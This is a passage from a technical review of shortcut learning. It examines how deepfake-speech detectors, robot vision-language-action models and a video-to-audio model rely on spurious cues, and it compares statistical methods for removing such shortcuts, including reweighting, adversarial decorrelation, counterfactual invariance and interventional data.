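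The researchers added four seconds of silence or noise to the start or end of test recordings. This leaves the voice unchanged, so it should not affect a detector that relies only on the voice. They compared detectors trained with a standard method of distorting recordings to detectors trained with a broader set of changes, which included trimming silences. They trained both kinds with and without data from a newer edition of the benchmark.

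The table shows a detection cost that combines missed fakes and false alarms, so lower is better. For these results, the researchers padded only the fake recordings. The last two columns are derived from the relative increases the paper reports.

| Training | Original cost | Silence added at start | Silence added at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2019 data | 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Standard, both editions | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
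| With trimming, 2019 data | 0.203 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| With trimming, both editions | 0.261 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The standard detector trained on 2019 data clearly relied on silence. Adding the newer data reduced but did not eliminate the damage, because silences in the newer recordings also differed between real and fake speech.

The paper reports results as relative increases, which exaggerate the contrast between the methods. Silence at the start raised the standard detector's cost by a factor of about 65, compared with 1.5 for the detector trained with trimming. In absolute terms the increases were 0.26 and 0.10, and the detector trained with trimming still had the higher cost after the edit. The paper describes the detectors trained with trimming as fully decoupled from the shortcut. The results fit this description better when the researchers padded real recordings as well. The cost of the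 2019 detector trained with trimming then fell slightly, to 0.18, while the standard one's still rose to about 0.26.

The same issue affects a comparison between benchmarks. On the 2021 edition, noise at the start raised the standard detector's cost by only 67 per cent, which the paper attributes to differences in how that edition handles silence. But the cost was already 0.302 without the noise, so the absolute increase was 0.20, not far below the 0.26 for the same edit on the 2019 recordings.

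The length of the padding could also be a problem, because the detectors take inputs of about four seconds and padding at the start might push out most of the speech. Padding at the end should not do this if the detector keeps the beginning of each recording, and it still raised the standard detector's cost about 45-fold. The evidence of a shortcut therefore does not depend on padding at the start.

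Compressing speech with a telephone codec hurt both kinds of detector by similar proportions (81 and 68 per cent for the two trained on 2019 data), which suggests generally harder conditions rather than a shortcut that only some detectors use. Removing all frequencies below 2 kHz from both real and fake speech also hurt every detector, but this edit probably destroys genuine evidence of synthesis. A drop in accuracy after an edit is evidence of a shortcut only if the edit leaves the intended features intact.

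### Robots that follow the camera angle

Robots make it easier to tell a shortcut from ordinary failure, because an observer can see which task the robot attempts. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, studied vision-language-action models, which control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. In one simulation, they trained the models on two tasks, picking up a bowl from one place or from another, and filmed each task from a different camera angle. The instruction was the intended feature and the camera angle was the shortcut. Confounding was perfect, so either was enough to identify the task during training.

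The researchers then paired the instruction for one task with the camera angle of the other. They counted an attempt as following the shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl. The table gives averages over three training runs for the largest difference in camera angle.

| Model | Success, training combinations | Success, crossed combinations | Followed the camera angle |
|---|---|---|---|
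| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |

SmolVLA and π0 both did badly on the crossed combinations, but in different ways. π0 carried out the wrong task almost every time, while SmolVLA never went for the wrong bowl but failed at the right task in most attempts. Measuring only success would have mostly hidden this difference.

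The models learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone did not determine whether they relied on the shortcut. SmolVLA-V1, a variant of SmolVLA built on an earlier vision-language model, had a rate of 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points between training runs. This fits the earlier result that, under perfect confounding, training error does not distinguish between the two predictors, so other factors determine which one a model learns.

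Gerigk and colleagues repeated the test with a physical robot that had to place a cup on the left or the right. When only the cup's colour indicated the task in training, SmolVLA-V1 followed the colour in 17.5 per cent of crossed trials. When a blue towel in the background also appeared with one of the tasks, it followed these cues in every crossed trial. SmolVLA's rate rose from 0 to 27.5 per cent. These figures are less certain than the simulation results because they come from one training run per condition, with 40 crossed trials each.

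The researchers also looked for the shortcut inside the models. Let h be the model's internal representation of the action it is about to take on a crossed example. Let c_task be the average representation for the training combination with the same instruction, and c_cue the average for the one with the same camera angle. They define the action margin as

$$m = \frac{\lVert h-c_{\text{task}}\rVert - \lVert h-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

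A positive value means the planned action is closer to the one the camera angle suggests. Ranking 21 combinations of model and camera difference by this value gave nearly the same order as ranking them by shortcut rate in the robot trials (a rank correlation of 0.83). A developer could compute the value without running the robot, because it requires only the first image of each recording.

Blocking the flow of information from the image to the action in early layers generally moved the representation away from the shortcut. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to correct the image's influence, but in π0 this correction was weak or in the wrong direction.

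### An edit without a clear answer

In *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, removing the colour from videos changed the type of sound that the video-to-audio model MMAudio produced about as often as noise did. Without the comparison to noise, the colour edits would have looked like good evidence of a shortcut. Removing colour and adding noise both changed the sound more often than playing the videos backwards, which did so only 44 per cent of the time even though it alters the event itself.

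The random patches in the COVID-19 study had the same purpose as the noise in the MMAudio test. Swapping the markers in the COVID-19 study had a much larger effect than nearly all the random changes, but the effect of the colour edits on MMAudio did not stand out from that of the noise.

The MMAudio researchers also could not predict how the sound should change, because they did not know which colours had gone with which sounds in the model's training data. By contrast, DeGrave and colleagues expected a marker from a positive image to raise the predicted odds of COVID-19, and Gerigk and colleagues knew which bowl the camera angle indicated. If MMAudio does use colour, a recoloured video should produce the sound of events that usually have the new colour, and noise should not. The experiment could not check this because it showed only whether the sound changed.

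The researchers then fine-tuned MMAudio to respond less to recolouring. On a separate set of videos, the share of sounds that changed when the colour was removed fell from 71 to 54 per cent. But the share also fell from 83 to 71 per cent for noise and from 58 to 43 per cent for reversed videos, and it hardly changed for rotated colours. The training seems to have made the model less sensitive in general, so these results are not evidence of a separate colour shortcut.

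### Choosing between the tests

If a model already exists, matching is often the easiest test, because it needs only the model's predictions and good records. It can reveal reliance on many variables at once, including ones nobody could edit out of an image. For example, editing the left-right marker in Zech and colleagues' X-rays would have missed most of the traces of the hospital. But matching covers only recorded variables, needs enough similar patients, and does not distinguish useful risk factors from shortcuts.

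Crossed combinations show more clearly which of two features a model uses, provided the two features imply different answers. A robotics laboratory can create these combinations, but a hospital usually has to find them in its records. In the ward example, about 34 of the 343 severe patients are on ward A. If a model predicts better recovery for them than for equally severe patients on the same dose on ward B, it is using the ward. If the confounding were perfect, no severe patients would be on ward A, and the developer would need data from elsewhere.

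Editing a single factor compares a case with itself, so differences between patients cannot explain the result. This works well when the feature is a separate object, such as a marker or a stretch of silence, but badly when the edit also damages the intended feature or makes the input unlike anything in the model's training data. Detecting these problems requires a control edit of similar size.

Retraining with different prevalences, as Zech and colleagues did, shows that a correlation in the training data causes a network to rely on the correlated feature. None of the tests on a finished model can establish this. But the result applies to the newly trained networks and not necessarily to a model already in use.

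All these tests can only check features that someone has suspected or at least recorded. Saliency maps and image-altering networks can suggest features to test but can also miss some. When a model passes, as Gale and colleagues' did, the result is evidence that it doesn't rely on the tested features. It is much weaker evidence about other features, unless the model's accuracy is so high that another shortcut could hardly explain it.

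## What blocks the path, and what only hides it

A developer who finds that a model relies on the ward label can correct it in several ways. Some methods require data on every patient's severity, some require knowing that the ward is the shortcut, some require data from several settings, and a few reportedly need none of these. Many are designed to make the predictions unrelated to the confounder or the shortcut, but a model can meet that condition and still use the shortcut.

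### Subtracting the confounder from the predictions

Suppose the training records include the exact confounder C, but the model receives only other inputs X. By the omitted variable theorem, standard training then adds E[g(C) | X] to the inputs' true effect f(X). A common remedy, called regressing out, takes each prediction and subtracts the average prediction for people with the same value of C. Pfeuffer and colleagues substitute the theorem into this subtraction to find out what remains:

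$$\underbrace{f(X)-E[f(X) \mid C]}_{\text{residual effect}} \;+\; \underbrace{E[g(C) \mid X]-E\big[E[g(C) \mid X] \,\big|\, C\big]}_{\text{leftover bias}}$$

The first part is the residual effect from the earlier decomposition, which might reasonably be the target for someone who wants to exclude the confounder's influence through the inputs. The second part reflects how the model's implicit estimate of a person's confounder, C, differs from its average estimate for people with the same true value. This part averages zero at every level of C, so checking for a correlation with C will not detect it. It disappears if the inputs reveal C exactly or not at all, but generally not in between.

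In the linear example, a model that receives the treatment T and the shortcut S learns coefficients of 1.66 and 1.18. Regressing out the confounder turns its predictions into

$$1.66\,(T-0.8C) + 1.18\,(S-C)$$

The correct residual effect is T − 0.8C. The new predictions are uncorrelated with severity, but the coefficient of S has not changed, so moving a patient to another ward changes the prediction as much as before. In Pfeuffer and colleagues' simulated images, the bias also remained after this correction and grew with the confounder's effect.

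### Decorrelating during training

Adversarial training is meant to prevent the problem earlier. Typically, a second network is trained to predict the confounder from the main network's internal representation, and the main network is trained to make this impossible. Pfeuffer and colleagues study an idealised version, which finds the function h(X) with the lowest squared error among those that satisfy E[h(X) | C] = 0.

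Their proof starts from the standard prediction, which is β₀ plus f̂(X) = f(X) + E[g(C) | X]. Since this is the conditional mean of the outcome, the error of any h splits into two parts:

$$E[(Y-\beta_0-h)^2] = E[(Y-\beta_0-\hat f)^2] + E[(\hat f-h)^2]$$

Only the last term depends on h, so training picks the permitted function closest to f̂. If part of the inputs' effect is mediated, f itself is not permitted, because its average varies with C. The residual effect is not available either, because computing it requires C, which the model does not receive. The solution therefore differs from both. (The proof assumes that no function of the inputs exactly reproduces a function of the confounder, apart from constants.)

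But the constraint does remove the confounder's direct effect. Any h that satisfies the constraint averages zero at every level of C, so it is uncorrelated with g(C), and the size of g(C) doesn't affect the solution. If none of the inputs' effect is mediated, the solution is exactly f. When adversarial training fails, it therefore distorts the effect of the inputs, whereas regressing out fails by leaving the confounder's effect in place.

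In the linear example, the constraint on h = aT + bS is 0.8a + b = 0, and the best permitted predictor is 0.69T − 0.55S. It gives the ward a negative weight to cancel the dose's information about severity. The cancellation works only while the hospital keeps assigning beds the same way.

The table compares the methods' excess squared errors. In the last column, T and S keep their variances but no longer depend on C.

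| Predictor | T | C | S | Same hospital | T and S no longer follow C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcome for everyone | 0 | – | 0 | 8.20 | 5.00 |
| Standard training on T and S | 1.66 | – | 1.18 | 0.59 | 6.17 |
| Regressing out C | 1.66 | −2.50 | 1.18 | 8.34 | 22.46 |
| Decorrelating during training | 0.69 | – | −0.55 | 7.95 | 4.48 |
| Including C | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Including C, then averaging over it | 1 | – | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

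In the original hospital, decorrelating during training does barely better than predicting the average for everyone, and regressing out does worse. Most of the variation in the outcome follows severity, and both methods discard that variation. Pfeuffer and colleagues note that corrections of this kind have removed too much information in some neuroimaging studies. Many adversarial methods therefore have a setting that trades accuracy against correlation, but the trade-off is hard to interpret.

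### Adding the confounder to the last layer

Regressing out C works if it is done before fitting the model instead of afterwards. In the linear example, subtracting what C predicts from the inputs and the outcome gives T − 0.8C, S − C and Y − 2.8C. Regressing the last on the other two gives coefficients of 1 and 0, the true effects.

Pfeuffer and colleagues use this idea in the last-layer refit described earlier. A network trained on one half of the data supplies the features, Φ. On the other half, the researchers subtract from each feature and from the outcome the part that the confounder predicts, an operation written M, and then fit new last-layer coefficients by ridge regression:

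$$\hat\beta = (\Phi^\top M \Phi + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Phi^\top M\,y$$

They fit the confounder's effect to the part of the outcome that the features leave unexplained, then repeat the procedure with the halves swapped. For a new person with inputs x, they average the model's predictions over the n values of the confounder in the training data:

$$\hat y(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat E[Y \mid X=x,\, C=c_i]$$

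This average is the adjustment formula with the inputs in place of the dose. A developer can compute it without knowing the new person's confounder value, using the confounder's distribution in the target population instead. The formula can also require predictions for combinations of inputs and confounder that never occur, such as an old person's brain at the age of 45. With no data for those combinations, the developer has to rely on the assumption that the two effects add up.

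Averaging increases error where the confounding persists. In the linear example, it raises the excess error in the original hospital from 0 to 4, whereas standard training on T and S gives 0.59. A developer who has each new patient's exact severity and only wants accurate predictions should skip the averaging.

The brain-scan test described earlier used data on 14,617 people for training and 4,505 for testing. The researchers resampled the data so that age and sex were both correlated with heavy drinking, and treated age as the confounder and sex as the signal. Controlling for age recovered most of the accuracy lost to confounding, but only when the features and the last layer were trained on separate data.

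When training data were balanced by age, splitting the sample lowered accuracy because each stage had only half the examples, but swapping the halves recovered the loss. Using three parts instead of two made the results vary less between runs but increased computing time from 40 to about 100 minutes per run.

The brain-scan test is also artificial because the signal was sex, so controlling for sex as well as age removed most of the model's predictive power. The experiment therefore shows that the method can separate two demographic traits visible in a scan, but not that it can isolate brain changes related to drinking.

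The method fails if nobody recorded the confounder, and corrects only part of the bias if the record is noisy. It also fails if the network learned only the shortcut, because refitting the last layer cannot add the missing feature. The propensity-based tree models described earlier also need measured confounders.

### Reweighting the data

A developer may instead know which feature is the shortcut. In *Causally motivated shortcut removal using auxiliary labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) assume that the training data include a label for the shortcut, which the model will not need after training. In their graph, Y → X ← S, the outcome Y and the shortcut S both affect the input X, and they are correlated although neither causes the other. For example, a disease and the type of scanner might both affect an X-ray, and be correlated because of where the data came from.

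Their weights make the outcome and the shortcut independent in the training data:

$$u(y,s) = \frac{P(Y=y)\,P(S=s)}{P(Y=y,\,S=s)}$$

Suppose half the patients are sick, and scanner B took the X-rays of 90 per cent of the sick patients and 10 per cent of the healthy ones. Scanner and disease become independent if we weight each sick patient not scanned on B and each healthy patient scanned on B by 5, and every other patient by 0.56. If the disease affects one part of the X-ray and the model can read that part exactly, the best predictor on the weighted data uses only that part. Its error stays the same however the scanner and the disease are related, as long as the prevalence does not change.

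The weights require overlap: every combination of outcome and shortcut must occur. They become unstable well before overlap fails. When the outcome and shortcut agree in 90 per cent of patients, a weighted average from 1,000 patients is about as precise as an unweighted one from 360. At 99 per cent agreement, the equivalent number falls to about 40.

Weighting may also do little for a model that can fit every training example. With long training on log-loss, a linear classifier like the one Puli and colleagues use approaches the same max-margin solution whatever positive weights the examples have.

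Makar and colleagues therefore add a penalty that grows as the distributions of the network's internal representations for the two scanners differ more. In the weighted data, the part of the X-ray that reflects the disease is independent of the scanner, so a network that uses only that part has the same distribution for both scanners.

Without the weights, this penalty would be harmful. A perfect model would diagnose 90 per cent of scanner B's patients as sick and 10 per cent of the others. If its output had to be independent of the scanner, it would diagnose the same share of both groups as sick, and its accuracy could be at most 60 per cent. Adversarial training on the original data has the same problem. In the weighted data, half of each group is sick, so the penalty does not conflict with a correct diagnosis.

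Makar and colleagues report that their approach makes models more robust. They also find that it learns more efficiently from limited data than the usual forms of regularisation, even when there is no shortcut, so it does not always reduce accuracy.

This result concerns tasks where a robust predictor could in principle do as well as any other on the original data. A robust predictor loses more accuracy on that data if the real signs of disease are unclear. Suppose those signs are right 80 per cent of the time, the scanner's identity is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The best model follows the scanner and is right 90 per cent of the time, while one that ignores it is right 80 per cent. Ignoring the scanner is more accurate only if the scanner's identity becomes right less than 80 per cent of the time.

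### The wrong graph

The same weights would damage the hospital model, because there the inputs affect recovery instead of the other way round. Take severe patients on the high dose, 73 per cent of whom recover on either ward. The weights that make recovery independent of ward multiply the odds of recovery for such a patient by

$$\frac{\text{odds of recovery overall}}{\text{odds of recovery on the patient's ward}}$$

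In the weighted data, about 63 per cent of these patients recover on ward A and 80 per cent on ward B. A model that had exact severity and ignored the ward before the weighting would now learn to use the ward. The correct weights for this graph would make the ward independent of severity and dose, so computing them requires the true confounder.

Records often contain dozens of candidates for the shortcut. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, extend the approach to cases where nobody knows in advance which labels matter. Their example is diagnosing an eye disease from images when the records also give the camera type, age, sex and medical history. They apply two tests to each label:

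- If the label is independent of the disease once the other labels are known, they drop it.
- If the image still contains information about the label once the disease and the other labels are known, they keep it.

The second test uses the outputs of a network trained to predict the labels from the image, because independence tests lose power when applied to a whole image. The test is run on separate data from those used to train the network. Dropping irrelevant labels also makes overlap easier to satisfy, since only combinations of the disease and the remaining labels have to occur.

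When labels take many values, Zheng and Makar estimate the weights by shuffling outcomes among patients and training a classifier to distinguish shuffled records from real ones. Each record's weight is the classifier's odds that the record is shuffled. The procedure still depends on the assumed graph, and it cannot detect an unlabeled shortcut.

### Editing the shortcut

Reweighting cannot help if every severe patient is on ward B, because the missing combinations have no examples to weight. Editing the inputs can create those combinations. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* does this by recolouring each video and penalising any change in the predicted sound:

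$$E[(f(x)-Y)^2] + \lambda\, E[(f(x)-f(x'))^2]$$

Here x′ is the input x with a different value of the shortcut S and everything else unchanged. A predictor whose penalty is zero is counterfactually invariant, meaning that changing only S never changes its output.

The paper's theorem is that, among all counterfactually invariant predictors, the causal predictor μ(T, C), the average outcome given treatment and confounder, has the lowest training error. A predictor's excess error is its average squared distance from μ(T, C). An invariant predictor depends only on T and C, so it can reach zero excess error only by equalling μ(T, C) for every combination of T and C in the data. Changing how S relates to C then has no effect on its error. The shortcut predictor has the same training error, but it is not invariant, so the penalty rules it out.

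In a linear model, if the new values of S are drawn independently from its usual distribution, the penalty is 2λVar(S) times the squared coefficient of S, so it is a ridge penalty on the shortcut alone. The ridge regression described earlier moved weight onto S because it also penalised the confounder's coefficient, which this penalty does not.

The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The developer knows the shortcut and can change it.
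- The edit changes nothing else.
- The shortcut has no effect on the outcome.
- The input reveals both the confounder and the shortcut exactly.
- The model can represent the causal predictor, and training finds it.

The paper acknowledges that the result is nearly true by definition under these assumptions. It also gives no guarantee for finite samples or for a particular value of λ.

In simulations with perfect confounding, the penalty cut post-change error from 0.18 to 0.002 but raised error under training conditions from 0.0010 to 0.0019. When colour matched the event in at most 80 per cent of cases, plus chance matches, the uncorrected network did slightly better even after the change, because it had already learned to use the event.

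The drop in performance under training conditions was clearer on images of handwritten digits, where the digit determined a tone and the digit's colour was the shortcut. With the penalty, accuracy under those conditions fell from 100 to 98 per cent, and the squared error of the predicted sound rose from 0.001 to 0.037. After the colours changed, accuracy was 93 per cent with the penalty and 16 per cent without it.

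The simpler method of training on the recoloured videos with their original sounds did about as well as the penalty, with an error of 0.0012 compared with 0.0011. The edited examples therefore matter more than the form of the penalty. The penalty does better when labels are scarce, because it also works on videos without sound. With labels for only 2 per cent of the examples, its error was about a third lower.

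### Edits that miss something

Suppose each level of severity has its own ward and its own colour of admission form. If a developer edits only the ward, a model can still infer severity from the form's colour and satisfy the penalty. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* proves that, if several features each determine the confounder in training, the excess error vanishes only when the edits cover all of them. In the worst case, editing most of them gives no protection, because any feature left unedited still determines the confounder.

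Edits may also change too little or too much. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite texts at test time. For example, when the task is to infer a person's occupation from a biography, the model changes only the names and pronouns that indicate gender. The method requires the developer to know the shortcut and its possible values. If the model misses an indirect clue to gender or changes a detail about the job, the edit no longer isolates gender.

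Averaging a finished model's predictions over all edited versions would make the result invariant, but might not recover the causal predictor. For example, the linear shortcut predictor infers severity entirely from the ward, so its excess error is 8 when bed assignment no longer depends on severity. Averaging its predictions over all wards reduces this to 4, the error of a model that ignores severity. The averaging removes the shortcut, but it can't supply information about severity that the model never learned to extract.

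### What is lost with the shortcut

If the record of the confounder is noisy, the theorem's assumption that the input reveals the confounder exactly fails, and the shortcut S contains useful information about the confounder. As the linear example showed, removing S then moves the coefficient of T further from its true value and raises the error, both when nothing changes and when doctors begin to randomise the treatment. The tabular benchmark, where models with all the features did best, suggests that this loss can matter in practice. Recording severity more accurately, where possible, is better than either keeping or removing S, because it reduces both the weight on S and the bias in the treatment coefficient.

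### Why a smaller representation does not help

Developers have also tried to remove shortcuts by redesigning the network. One design passes the input through a narrow bottleneck meant to keep only information about the important cause. Another makes sound and video share a representation meant to describe the event behind both.

Under perfect confounding, neither design favours the event. If S = π(C) for a one-to-one function π, then S and C contain the same information in the training data, so a code for the ward is exactly as compact as a code for severity and predicts the outcome equally well. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* proves that a bottleneck may therefore encode either one. Compression can still produce a code for severity, but it doesn't guarantee one.

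It did fail in the simulations. After the change, the error was 0.18 for the ordinary network, 0.16 with a bottleneck and 0.15 with a shared representation that also had to reconstruct the video. Reconstructing the video requires colour, so the shared representation had to contain the shortcut. When colour and event were only partly confounded, the bottleneck did worse than the ordinary network (0.0049 compared with 0.0026 at a confounding strength of 0.95).

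The researchers also used a simple classifier to try to recover the shortcut from each network's internal representation. It succeeded every time with the ordinary and bottleneck networks, but only 24 per cent of the time with the network trained on edits, where guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time. The classifier still recovered the event from that network every time.

### Data from interventions

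Sometimes a developer can change the shortcut in the world instead of in the input, for example by assigning beds by lottery for a month. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, study how to combine a little such data with a lot of ordinary data. In their graph, the outcome causes the shortcut in the ordinary data, and both affect the input. Setting the shortcut at random removes the arrow from the outcome to the shortcut.

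They show that adding interventional data to standard training is not enough to remove the shortcut. In a linear model, the best predictor for the mixture still uses it unless all the data are interventional. Pooling data from two hospitals gave a similar average in the earlier example.

RepLIn learns one representation for the outcome and one for the shortcut, and penalises dependence between them only on the interventional examples. In the other examples the outcome and shortcut are dependent, so the penalty would remove useful information, as it does in unweighted data. Another term rewards each representation for staying informative about its own label, since two uninformative representations would also be independent.

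In the linear case, independence allows two useful solutions: each representation can use its own feature, or each can use the other's. Sreekumar and Boddeti derive how much interventional data is enough for the correct solution to have the lower training error. If the ordinary data follow S = wY and the variances and other coefficients are all 1, the share β of interventional examples should satisfy

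$$\beta \ge 1-\frac{1}{|w|} \quad\text{and}\quad \beta \ge \min\left(\frac{1}{3},\, \frac{1}{w^2}\right)$$

A third of the data is enough when w = 1, and three quarters when w = 4. Neither share is necessary, so a smaller one may work.

The paper compares several methods on simulated points arranged like a windmill. The blade on which a point lies gives the outcome, and its distance from the centre gives the shortcut. In ordinary data, the outcome and the shortcut always match. Invariant risk minimisation looks for a representation on which the same final predictor is best in every environment, and group DRO minimises the error in the worst environment. Both methods treat ordinary and interventional data as two environments. Resampling draws equally from both. The last column is derived from the relative drops in accuracy that the paper reports.

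| Method | Accuracy after intervention, 50% interventional data | 10% | 1% | Accuracy on ordinary data, 10% interventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77% | 63% | 60% | about 100% |
| Standard, with resampling | 74% | 74% | 70% | about 94% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 78% | 79% | 72% | about 94% |
| Group DRO | 80% | 80% | 72% | about 85% |
| RepLIn, with resampling | 88% | 88% | 78% | about 96% |

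With 1 per cent interventional data, standard training did no better than always giving the more common answer, which is right 60 per cent of the time. RepLIn did best after the intervention and lost only about 4 points on ordinary data, but unlike the other methods, it used information about which variable the intervention had changed. No method came close to perfect accuracy after the intervention, although a point's position determines its blade exactly.

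Without resampling, RepLIn's performance depends heavily on how much of the data is interventional. It reached 88 per cent when half the data was interventional, but only 68 per cent, below both invariant risk minimisation and group DRO, when 1 per cent was.

Methods that use environments require the shortcut's link to the outcome to differ between environments. If every hospital sends severe patients to ward B, the ward looks like a stable predictor. Pfeuffer and colleagues add that the causal relations must stay the same across environments, a condition that fails if hospitals differ in how well a treatment works.

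### When nobody knows the shortcut

*Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) tries to remove shortcuts from images without any labels for them. It places a small "lens" network in front of the classifier and trains the lens to make the classifier fail by altering the image. One part of the lens chooses where to edit and another part generates the replacement:

$$I' = A \cdot R + (1-A) \cdot I$$

Here I is the original image, R is the replacement, and A is close to 1 where the lens edits the image. The lens has limited capacity and training penalizes it for changing the image, so it should be able to remove only small, simple features. The classifier then has to learn from what remains.

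This doesn't require knowing the shortcut, but it assumes that shortcuts are simpler than real signals. That assumption fits a watermark or a metal token, but not the hospital traces that Zech and colleagues found across most of the X-ray. If the real sign of disease is itself small and simple, such as a thin fracture line, the lens could remove it instead of the shortcut.

Margin-control losses also need no shortcut labels, but they rely on training examples that break the pattern. Perfect confounding leaves no such examples, and a method without information about the shortcut has no basis for preferring severity to the ward. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* tried splitting the representation into shared and private parts without specifying which feature was the shortcut. This failed as badly as ordinary training, and the paper identifies discovering unknown shortcuts as the main open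 problem.
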